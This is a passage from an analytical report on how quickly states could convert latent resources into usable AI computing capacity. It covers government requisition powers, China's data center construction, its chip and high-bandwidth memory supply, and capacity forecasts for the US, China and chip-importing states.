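Anthropic said it would use Colossus 1 to give its subscribers more capacity, so these chips went from training models to serving them. Converting a serving fleet to training is harder, because all the chips in a training run work on the same model and exchange results after every step, typically every few seconds. A serving fleet may have fast connections inside each server or rack but slow ones between them. To train on it, the operator would have to add switches and as many fast fiber links as Colossus 1 has, which would probably take months, including the time to get the equipment.

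Many cloud companies give their large AI halls a network built for training from the start because they don't know what customers will want. Switching such a hall from serving users to training a model mostly requires changes in software. Engineers have to move users to other servers or cut them off, load the training program and the data, and set up storage for the saved copies of the model. They also have to set the scheduling system, which normally divides the chips among thousands of small jobs, to reserve them all for one job. An experienced team might make the switch in days or weeks.

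The company whose model is running may not be able to order the change. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models partly through cloud companies and may lack operational control over the chips used for this. A government that wanted those chips would have to deal with the cloud company.

SpaceX's plans for Colossus 1 show how hard it is to combine existing sites. According to The Next Web, the company wanted to train Grok on Colossus 1 and two other campuses together, each more than 10 miles away, but ran into delays on the connections, an aging network and a mixture of chip generations. xAI had already trained Grok 3 at Colossus 1, so Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* goes too far in concluding that the site couldn't be used to train Grok.

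The network is a more likely cause of the failure than distance or the mix of chips, because slow links between sites can hold up every chip at once. Light travels 10 miles of fiber in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so distance alone doesn't explain the failure. The mix of chips doesn't seem to be the main cause either. robonomics assumes that Colossus 1 has 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s (which have the same peak speed) and 30,000 GB200s. If every chip had to work at the pace of an H100, the site would lose only about 16% of its capacity. Any older chips would make the loss larger, unless engineers left them out.

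If two sites train a model with a trillion parameters together, each has to send the other about 2 terabytes of updates after every step. If each step takes 10 seconds, the link between them has to carry 1.6 terabits a second in each direction. Dedicated fiber with modern equipment can carry this, and Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centers. An ordinary 100-gigabit line would need 160 seconds for each exchange, so the chips would be idle nearly all the time.

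Researchers have found ways for sites to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites merge their results. If the two sites exchanged updates only every 100 steps, the 100-gigabit line would be busy for 160 of every 1,000 seconds, and training could continue during the transfers. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1 on machines on three continents. But the model had only 10 billion parameters and took about 6 × 10²² operations, nearly 6,000 times fewer than the 100-day run. A few large sites with good fiber between them look like a realistic basis for a frontier model, but using hundreds of small sites would be risky.

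### What a government would have to take

A government can rent chips if an operator has some free, but few do. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. To get a large number of chips quickly, the government would probably need the power to end other customers' use of them. The US government has the right under the Defense Production Act to go first in the queue for new chips, but that right doesn't determine who uses the chips already installed.

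The same act also lets the president allocate services and facilities for national defense. That might cover cloud computing, but using the power to evict existing customers would very likely end up in court. The original 1950 act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The US government might therefore need a new law to take over a data center, and the constitution would require it to pay compensation for any private property it took.

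Britain has a more direct route in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations that requisition property, with or without compensation. The regulations require a genuine emergency and Parliament's approval within a week, and they lapse after 30 days. The government would have to renew them three times to complete a 100-day training run.

Besides owning the building, the government needs the operator's staff, passwords and spare parts, and a rule that protects the operator from its customers' claims. This is hardest where the customer is foreign. Malaysia's government, for example, could send police to the large AI data centers in Johor, but a foreign customer could remotely delete its models and software before losing control, and a foreign supplier could stop repairing the machines. The government would have working chips for a while, but it would need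 its own model and engineers.

At the rates Anthropic and Google agreed to pay SpaceX, 100,000 processors would cost about $1.3 billion to $2.8 billion for 100 days, which is a small sum for a rich state. Users would notice the loss more. At OpenAI's ratio, 100,000 H100e serve about 115 million people, who would have to share the remaining chips or go without. Anthropic doubled its five-hour usage limits for Claude Code, its programming tool, on most paid plans when it announced the Colossus deal. It would presumably have to tighten those limits again if a government took the chips away.

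A government could take chips from users whose loss would do less harm. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading US developers together used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, while Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million. Many of the remaining chips are used to select advertisements and posts for social media or to run smaller companies' software. Cutting back on advertising would cost companies money but interrupt few essential services. A government that wanted to train a model would first have to find out which of these chips share a fast enough network, but almost any of them could run a mass service.

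## China's build times and chip supply

China is the main real example of a state with large latent capacity but much less fielded capacity than its rival. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper that defends export controls, McGuire writes that China equals or surpasses the United States in electricity generation and research talent. But US and allied rules keep Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips and the machines that make them.

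ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. More than a third is in data centers abroad. The remaining 1.8 million H100e are in China and make up about 9% of the world's AI computing power.

### Horinger and other sites

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is building a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The area is one of ten data center clusters in a 2021 government plan, according to Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*. The table combines estimates from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, *Alibaba Zhangbei* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. The last covers a campus that ByteDance may own and use.

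| Site and milestone | First visible work | Milestone date | Days | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, first building | Oct. 8, 2023 | June 11, 2025 | 612 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| Horinger, three buildings | Oct. 8, 2023 | Aug. 18, 2026 | 1,045 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| VNET Bayin, first building | Mar. 25, 2024 | July 1, 2025 | 463 | 38 MW | 21,000 |
| VNET Bayin, four buildings | Mar. 25, 2024 | Dec. 1, 2025 | 616 | 221 MW | 123,000 |
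| Zhangbei, three buildings | May 1, 2024 | Sept. 17, 2025 | 504 | 85 MW | 16,000 |
| Zhangbei, six buildings | May 1, 2024 | Jan. 3, 2026 | 612 | 169 MW | 32,000 |

The first halls took 15 to 20 months. The first building at Abilene took 16 months and had more power than any of them. After that, Horinger added only about 9 megawatts a month, compared with 55 at Abilene. VNET added 183 megawatts in five months, but Epoch AI's latest image of that site, from May 2026, shows no further halls in operation.

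These figures differ greatly from the construction times that Chinese companies advertise. Caixin Global (2026) reports that a data center takes 6 to 12 months to build in China and 12 to 24 months in the United States, and that a modular hall in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, can be ready in 100 days. The article relies heavily on a manager at Alibaba Cloud, who hopes such modules will be exported. The shorter times probably leave out site preparation.

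A megawatt in China also supports less computing power. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt and Zhangbei 190, while Abilene has 1,240. Alibaba filled Zhangbei with about 213,000 H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, according to Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data. The H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth, so Zhangbei is much better at running models for users than its H100e count suggests.

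Chip estimates are less certain than power estimates. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI lowered its figure for Horinger from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e and its figure for Huawei's campus in Wuhu, in eastern China, from 97,000 to 53,000. Its estimate of the IT power at Wuhu barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. It now thinks that nearly half of the chips in Wuhu are H20s, having previously assumed that they were all Huawei's own.

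### Slow construction or missing chips?

A data center hall can open late because construction is slow, power is unavailable, or the owner has no chips to put in it. At Horinger, Buildings 1 and 4 were both structurally complete by February 24, 2025, except for several cooling towers at Building 4. Building 1 was running within 107 days of that date, but Epoch AI didn't count Building 4 as operational for 442 days. Huawei probably didn't have racks ready for Building 4, since it would otherwise have been unlikely to wait a year for the last cooling towers.

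Huawei made about 800,000 chips that year, by Epoch AI's estimate, but few went to Horinger. By August 2025 the company had installed more than 238,000 in the southwestern province of Guizhou, according to a speech by Huawei board member Tao Jingwen in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

Huawei doesn't have many finished halls standing empty at Horinger, though. Building 2's shell was under construction in February 2025 but was not structurally complete until about June 2026, and Huawei had not started Building 3 by August 2026. The company probably timed construction to match when it expected to have chips and customers for the site. If so, the 1,045 days are a poor measure of how fast Chinese crews can build.

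VNET's campus fits this explanation too. Its eastern buildings took about a year each from land clearing to operation, while the western ones are on track for about two years. A shortage of chips or money could explain the difference, but a lack of experience can't, because the same company is building both.

Alibaba's first three buildings at Zhangbei took 504 days to build, even though the company could have stockpiled chips for them. Nvidia could sell H20s to China until April 2025, and the buildings opened that September. On this evidence, a lack of chips delayed the first hall at Horinger by a few months at most, but it may account for much of the delay to the later halls.

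In December 2025, Epoch AI saw snow in some of the fan openings at Zhangbei in satellite images and concluded that those fans were off, because warm air would have melted it. If a hall has a connected substation and complete cooling but its fans stay off for months, it lacks either chips or customers, and only delivery records or contracts could show which.

Electricity statistics would also help show how many racks are empty. Caixin Global reports that data centers in Ulanqab used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 85% more than a year earlier and an average of about 920 megawatts. Epoch AI says data centers typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity, so Ulanqab's would normally have 1.2 to 1.5 gigawatts of capacity. If the local grid company reported much more connected capacity than that, many of the racks would be empty. About 76% of the racks in the Horinger area are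 in use, but that figure probably includes ordinary servers.

Some builders have planned data centers before they had the chips. In 2025, Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* relayed a Bloomberg report on projects, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, that needed chips the United States did not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Construction in Xinjiang went ahead anyway, according to The Decoder.

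### Electricity

Power is much less of an obstacle in China than in the United States. Every site in the table had power within 20 months of the first visible work. At Zhangbei, a large substation was connected to transmission lines within 504 days. These dates don't include any earlier wait for permission to connect, but even with some months added, the total would probably be shorter than the two to four years common in busy US markets.

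Inland sites are also cheap to run. Electricity in Ulanqab costs 0.3 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, or about 5 US cents. Alibaba Cloud claims that a one-gigawatt data center saves 5 billion yuan a year there. That would put the price in the comparison city at about 0.9 yuan per kilowatt-hour, nearly three times as much, so the company probably chose a city with expensive electricity.

Some campuses get their power directly from wind and solar farms. Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* reports that the energy company Envision commissioned the first 120 megawatts of one such campus in August 2026. Epoch AI counts it as operational only from November 1, with computing capacity equivalent to 48,000 H100 chips.

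Caixin Global gives a forecast that all of China's data centers will use 700 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, or 5.3% of national electricity use. At the power per chip that Epoch AI assumes for Horinger, the chips Huawei is making in 2026 would need 2 to 3 gigawatts of IT power. With cooling, their annual electricity use would be roughly 3% to 5% of the 2030 forecast.

### Wafers from SMIC and Huawei

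The chipmaker SMIC makes most of the processors that Huawei designs. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers (7-nanometer generation or better) a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

By a rough calculation, Huawei would need about 6,400 of those wafers a month to make 1.5 million Ascend 950 chips a year, roughly a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026. The Ascend 950, Huawei's current chip, has two processor dies of about 400 square millimeters each. Epoch AI assumes in an example that 70% of the dies for a Huawei phone chip work. At the same defect density, the yield formula used earlier gives 35% for a 950 die, or about 49 working dies per wafer if a wafer has room for 140. The calculation also assumes that a fifth of the finished packages fail.

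SMIC would still have to take those wafers from an existing customer. Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that SMIC's most advanced stable process was running at more than 93% of capacity. Patel and colleagues think Huawei could give up some phone chips, because other Chinese phone makers can still buy theirs from TSMC.

McGuire is less optimistic about SMIC. He notes that the 950 is slower than Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, and takes this as a possible sign that SMIC can't make large AI chips in quantity. Many dies for the 910C came from TSMC, which made more than 2.9 million for Huawei in breach of export controls. Epoch AI's explanation is that Huawei made the dies smaller to get more working ones per wafer. The formula supports this, since a 665-square-millimeter die like the 910C's would have a yield of only 18%. On both explanations, SMIC's process has too many defects for very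 large dies.

According to Geopolitechs, the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Huawei had three fabs under construction, one due to start production that year and two in 2026. Together they were to exceed SMIC's output on comparable lines. That timing is plausible, since Chinese fabs have taken about two years to build on average, but Geopolitechs cautioned that the plans depended on getting enough foreign machines and improving yields quickly.

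The controls on those machines have been incomplete. Patel and colleagues write that Japan and the Netherlands often follow new US restrictions six months later or not at all, and that Chinese companies use the gap to buy years' worth of equipment. ASML could also still sell China its older DUV machine, which is good enough to make 7-nanometer chips.

China's chip supply depends on process technology as well as the number of wafers. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get past the 5-nanometer generation before 2030, because China's own EUV machines are unlikely to be ready by then.

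### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output more than wafers do. For years Huawei relied on Samsung and other foreign suppliers for it. The United States announced export controls on this memory on December 2, 2024, and gave companies until December 31 to comply. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, according to Patel and colleagues. They estimate China's total stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910C chips.

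Smuggling continued after that. Traders soldered memory to chips that didn't work and exported them to China, where buyers could recover the memory. But the stockpile is running out, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest in 2026. Its estimate for the year's production shows how many sources Huawei now has to combine:

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
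| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The total is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) by Epoch AI's count. That is less than 4% of the 23 million H100e that Nvidia will produce in 2026. Only one in six Ascend chips uses Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

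SemiAnalysis expects the memory maker CXMT to raise its capacity for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that five months pass between starting a wafer and finishing an AI chip. On that assumption, and if capacity rises evenly between those dates, the chips finished in 2026 would use the output of about 9,000 wafers a month on average, and those finished in 2028 about 60,000.

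Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei, and that the ratio will fall to 11 in 2028. But Nvidia's chips also do more computing with each gigabyte, and this advantage is growing:

gap in computing output = gap in memory × gap in computing power per gigabyte

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

With only Chinese memory, Huawei could therefore produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028, or around a million H100 equivalents. That is about eight times what Chinese memory supports in 2026.

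Epoch AI's 1% figure also leaves out chips like the 950PR, which don't need high-bandwidth memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading users' prompts, which takes more arithmetic and less memory bandwidth than writing the answers. If Huawei kept making 750,000 of them a year, they would add nearly 400,000 H100e to its 2028 output. Huawei's published plans don't include more chips of this kind, but it could change them if high-bandwidth memory stayed scarce.

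Smuggling memory couldn't close the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese producers supplied to it in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100e, less than Nvidia is making in 2026.

### Imported, smuggled and rented chips

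ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e breaks down as follows:

| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The smuggling estimate is especially uncertain. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of a single alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Smuggled chips may also be hard to use in a large cluster because Nvidia doesn't service them.

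The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips* reports that Taiwan is considering making unauthorized exports of AI chips to China a crime, which may close one of the routes. When Taiwanese authorities arrested suspected chip smugglers for the first time in May 2026, they could charge them only with document fraud.

Rented chips are the largest source, and many of them are newer than any that Chinese companies can legally buy. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large training runs because of the delay in sending data to and from China. This objection is weak because the chips in a Malaysian cluster mostly exchange data with each other during training. The greater risk for China is political, since the United States could order cloud companies to end the leases, and the Chinese government could not requisition data centers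 in Malaysia during a crisis.

Legal imports could have added the most to China's chip supply. In December 2025 the US government decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. McGuire calculated that importing 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. At one H100e each, they would also have more than doubled ChinaTalk's total. But shipments had not begun when Bloomberg reported on China's data center plan in mid-2026, and Nvidia later decided to stop shipping Hopper chips, including the H200, to China.

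### The $295 billion plan

China is drafting a plan to spend $295 billion on AI data centers over five years, according to Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. Many outlets have reported that China will spend this amount, but the sources said the draft was in early discussions and its details could change. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state funds. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centers and link them into a national network by 2028. At least 80% of the technology, including the AI chips, would come from Chinese suppliers.

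Some reports give a total of $735 billion, which includes investment in the power grid. Neither figure includes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, $295 billion would pay for nearly 8 gigawatts, or about 1.5 a year. China could probably build more for the same money, because labor, construction and components cost less there. But even 1.5 gigawatts a year would take at least half of the chips Huawei is making in 2026, and the state companies will have to compete with other buyers for them.

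Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, has started up a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Filling the site with Huawei's chips would take a third to a half of Huawei's output this year. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, which is at least half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce this year. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek's schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. China's government can finance data halls for all these projects, but production by Huawei and its competitors limits how fast they can be equipped with Chinese chips.

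### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Analysts who expect China to stay far behind usually compare Huawei with Nvidia. Analysts who are more confident about China ask whether it can meet its own needs, and they tend to count processor dies or whole systems.

| Source | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire | 2 million Ascends, 1% of Nvidia's computing output; at most 4 million and 2% | Earliest year in which China might make as much computing power as 3 million H200s |
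| Epoch AI, Chinese memory only | About 1% of Nvidia's output | About 1 million H100e, still 1% |
| Patel and colleagues | 80,000 advanced wafers a month at SMIC, enough for millions of Ascends if memory is available | – |
| Huawei's plans | Systems that link 15,488 chips | A chip with four times the performance of the 950 |
| Chinese government's draft plan | – | A national computing network, with at least 80% Chinese technology |

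Patel and colleagues were only partly optimistic about China's chip supply. They thought SMIC could make enough processor dies for a large domestic market, but predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign memory. Huawei is on course to make 1.5 million, about a third of them with foreign memory. Most of the difference comes from the 950PR, which uses slower memory that Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models.

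McGuire also underestimated how many chips Huawei would make. For 2025, he used 400,000 as his median and called 800,000 a very aggressive assumption, but Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei shipped about 812,000. His conclusion has held up better than his chip counts because the 950 is slower than the 910C and Nvidia has greatly increased its own output.

Tao Jingwen of Huawei said in August 2025 that Chinese hardware companies should be able to "largely overcome" US restrictions. Whether he was right depends on how fast demand grows. Around then, the research firm IDC expected China's AI computing power to rise from 1,037 exaflops in 2025 to 2,782 in 2028 (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second). If IDC counts 16-bit operations, the increase equals about 1.8 million H100s, and Huawei could supply nearly that much with its output in 2026 and 2028 alone.

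Demand already seems to be growing faster than that. Tao said that China's daily use of tokens had increased 300-fold since early 2024. In August 2026 Moonshot, another Chinese developer, stopped accepting new subscribers to keep its computing power for existing ones. Domestic chips are therefore unlikely to meet all of China's demand in 2027 or 2028, even if they meet a growing share of it.

Chinese chips will probably replace Western ones for running models before they do for training them. Blablová and Rahman (2025) examined 130 language models in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* and found that Chinese developers had used Western hardware for more than 90% of them. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. In DeepSeek's tests, Huawei's Ascend 910C achieved about 60% of an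 Nvidia H100's performance, compared with about 75% based on the chips' specifications.

DeepSeek has no plans to use its 160,000 new chips for training. They equal about 80,000 H100e, as much computing power as Huawei has at Horinger. If Huawei delivers them all in 2027 and still has enough chips left for the state's data centers, CXMT's memory production will probably have grown about as fast as SemiAnalysis expects.

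## How fast a state could turn latent capacity into working AI

A state's new AI capacity at any date is limited by whatever it has least of: finished halls, power or chips. Chips that it takes over from other users come on top of this, because they already have a hall and power:

F(t) = R(t) + min[H(t), P(t), C(t)]

All the terms are in H100e, and t is the number of months since the state's decision.

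- F is the fielded capacity that the state can use for its purpose.
- R is the capacity it has rented or taken over from other users.
- H is the capacity that new halls can hold and cool after fit-out.
- P is the capacity that the electricity connected to those halls can run.
- C is the capacity of the new chips that have arrived and that crews have installed.

Suppose that after a year a state has taken over 50,000 H100e and has new halls for 300,000 H100e, power for 200,000 and 120,000 H100e of new chips. It can use 170,000 H100e in total. Doubling the new power would add nothing, while another 80,000 H100e of chips would raise the total to 250,000.

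H and P depend on the type of chip, since a megawatt runs about 1,240 H100e at Abilene but only 480 at Horinger. The minimum also applies to each site separately, because spare power in one province doesn't help a data hall in another. A calculation from national totals therefore overestimates the result.

The state then has to do something with the chips:

finish = month in which F reaches the required amount + time to train or deploy

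A training run can use only chips in one cluster or in a few sites joined by fast links. A prepared team with 100,000 H100s needs about 5 to 11 months to train a model. Scattered chips can also help serve a model to many users, and a state that already has a model could start doing so within weeks. A state without one can download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may copy. *AI Breakout Time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, puts these models only 6 to 8 months behind the best closed ones.

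### The record site keeps growing

A state that wants to match the leading companies has to plan for the size their sites will have when its own is ready. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Over a 24-month construction project, the record would grow by a factor of

2^(24/7) ≈ 11

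Colossus 2 is the largest AI data center by Epoch AI's latest count, with computing power equivalent to 1,475,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If the growth trend held, the largest site would have the equivalent of about 16 million by the time a state that started building a copy of Colossus 2 today had finished.

The trend is based on only ten observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied the capacities and dates within their likely errors, 90% of the resulting growth rates were between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Growth over 24 months could therefore be anywhere from 5-fold to 26-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers a longer period, found a doubling time of nine months, or about sixfold growth in 24 months.

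Growth will probably pause first. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projects 3.5 million H100e at QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa in November 2027 and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion campus in January 2028, which it describes as a return to the trend. Hyperion would have 2.5 times today's record after 13 months, compared with 3.6 times on the trend. So a state that could finish a site by next summer would face nearly the same record as now. Epoch also reviewed the known sites that might set a record and concluded that growth is unlikely to exceed the trend through 2028, so growth by a factor of 11 by late 2028 is closer to an upper limit than to a central estimate.

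Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the record power capacity of an AI data center and seven months for the record computing capacity. The difference implies that computing capacity per megawatt at the record site grows about 1.4-fold a year, because the chips improve. A state without access to the newest chips would need a correspondingly larger site to keep up.

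Better algorithms reduce the computing a state needs, which is a serious objection to any fixed estimate of conversion time. Training Grok 4, still the largest run that Epoch AI lists, would take 145 days on 100,000 H100s with the methods of 2025. If methods keep improving threefold a year, training a model of the same quality would take 16 days after two years and about 5 after three. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

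These savings make it much easier to reach a fixed level of capability. They help less when a state wants to catch up, because the leaders also use better methods and probably have them first. Training computation at the frontier has also grown fivefold a year, so a state with a constant number of chips falls further behind even if it learns every new method immediately.

### A state with data centers and suppliers of its own

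The United States is the only state that hosts many of the largest AI data centers and has authority over the leading chip designer. We can estimate its operating capacity from chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that suppliers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, three times the total of a year earlier. It also estimates that new capacity sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which implies sales of another 33 million in 2026. Chips take one to two quarters to go from sale to operation, so about 33 to 42 million H100e would be running worldwide at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States. At that share, the United States would have 24 to 30 million H100e running at the end of 2026.

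The table assumes that the government makes its decision at the end of 2026. All the figures are rough estimates in millions of H100e.

| Time | Largest cluster for one run | All AI chips in the country | Binding link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8–1.5 | 30–38 | Control of installed chips, fast networks |
| 1 year | 1.5–3.5 | 60–70 | Halls and power at each site, memory for the country |
| 3 years | 7–24 | 160–310 | Power, memory and advanced wafers |
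| 5 years | 14–150 | 250–1,300 | New fabs, lithography machines, money |

The national figures are based on world sales doubling in 2027. For later years, the low figures are based on sales staying flat after 2027, and the high figures on sales continuing to double every year. The clusters in the first two rows are existing sites and future sites projected by Epoch AI. In the last two rows, the low figures are based on the record doubling every two years after January 2028, and the high figures on it doubling every nine months from now.

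The high figures in the last row are probably unattainable. Nvidia claims, according to Epoch AI, that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation. Even at that efficiency, 150 million H100e at one site would need about 22 gigawatts. Spending on AI chips and data centers is also approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts that the leading developers' fourfold yearly growth can last more than a few years unless AI transforms the economy.

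A chat service for all 340 million Americans would take only about 300,000 H100e, roughly 1% of the chips in the country, at OpenAI's ratio of about 1,150 users per H100e. Ten million constantly working AI agents would take more, about 4 million H100e or 15% of the chips, by the earlier estimate of 2.5 agents per H100. Newer chips reduce this share somewhat. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the average H100e now supports about 1.8 times as much agent work.

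A training run needs only one large site. A million H100s could complete a run of the size extrapolated for summer 2026 in about 80 days, including interruptions. A prepared team would have a usable model four to ten months after getting the cluster. American companies already have models of this class, so the government would gain little unless it could carry out a larger run than any company can.

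A state could try to combine sites. The five largest in Epoch AI's data add up to 4.9 million H100e, 3.3 times the record, or the equivalent of a year's growth. But they use different chips and have different owners, and Epoch AI notes that developers have demonstrated training across campuses only below frontier scale. Engineers would probably need months to link even two or three, and by then the companies would have built much of the difference themselves.

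### China

China's government could give one project a much larger share of the country's chips than the US government would need to. The domestic part of ChinaTalk's estimate is 1.8 million H100e, with a range of about 1.2 to 3 million. The table leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, since a foreign government could cut off access within days. All figures are in millions of H100e.

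| Time | Largest cluster for one run | All AI chips in China | Binding link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.1–0.4 | 1.2–3 | Installed chips |
| 1 year | 0.15–0.5 | 1.7–4 | High-bandwidth memory |
| 3 years | 0.4–3 | 4–9 | Memory and chip performance |
| 5 years | 1–15 | 10–45 | Process technology and EUV machines |

For 2027, the table adds 0.5 to 1.2 million H100e from domestic production and smuggling. For later years, it starts from Epoch AI's estimate of about a million H100e from Huawei in 2028. In the low case, output then grows 50% a year. In the high case, output reaches 18 million in 2030, the top of Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, and stays there. The cluster sizes in the last two rows are based on China putting a tenth to a third of its chips in one place.

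Halls and power matter only at the largest single sites. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Compute Coalition* that China has more than enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make. They put its 2024 electricity generation at nearly two and a half times that of the United States. A US decision on chip exports could shorten China's conversion time more than any measure China could take itself. The 3 million imported H200s in McGuire's example would roughly double the number of H100e in the second row.

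China could probably repeat a 2025 frontier run within a year. On 100,000 H100e of Ascend chips, a run the size of Grok 4 would take about six months if the chips fall as far short of their specifications as they did in DeepSeek's tests. A full one-gigawatt site with 400,000 H100e could complete a run of the size extrapolated for summer 2026 in seven or eight months. But the frontier would have advanced by then, and few Chinese teams have trained large models on domestic chips. Blablová and Rahman think that Chinese developers can train on domestic chips at a higher cost when they can't get Western ones. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

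The capacity of the largest AI data centers is rising so quickly that a site can expand substantially and still fall further behind. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI put Huawei's Horinger campus at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch's later figure for Colossus 2 lowers that share to 5.5%. Epoch projects that Horinger will grow by almost three quarters, to 141,000 H100e, by early 2028, but that would be less than 4% of Hyperion's projected capacity.

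China is better placed to serve users than to train models. A chat service for its 1.4 billion people would take about 1.2 million H100e at OpenAI's ratio of chips to users, or 40% to 100% of the chips now in the country. But Huawei's chips are relatively strong in memory bandwidth, which matters most for serving users. Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei makes with Chinese memory in 2028 to match the bandwidth of 2.8 million H100s, nearly three times the number they would match in arithmetic. A chat service for the whole population is therefore feasible within one to three years even without imports, but an agent for every office worker is not feasible in that time.

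### A rich state that must buy its chips

A rich state without advanced fabs depends on other countries' permission as well as its own speed. Construction times vary widely among such states. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large AI data center takes about 22 months from project approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany, compared with 24 in the United States. Approval here means that a project has its main permits and a plan for power, so the estimates exclude the time needed to choose a site and get those permits. The figures are uncertain because they combine completed projects with announced ones, and grid-powered projects with those that generate their own power.

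The Stargate campus in the UAE, which the Emirati company G42 owns and OpenAI is to use, shows how fast a favored buyer can build. Epoch AI's record starts in June 2025, when nothing was in operation. It projects 250,000 H100e by December 2026, 18 months after that start, and 2 million by January 2028, 31 months after it. If the second projection holds, the campus will be larger than any site in the world today.

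The next table is for a state that starts from almost nothing at the end of 2026 and finds willing sellers. It treats all the state's chips as if they were at one site.

| Time | H100e | Binding link | One large training run | Mass service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Up to 20,000 | Chips already in the country | No | Up to 23 million chat users |
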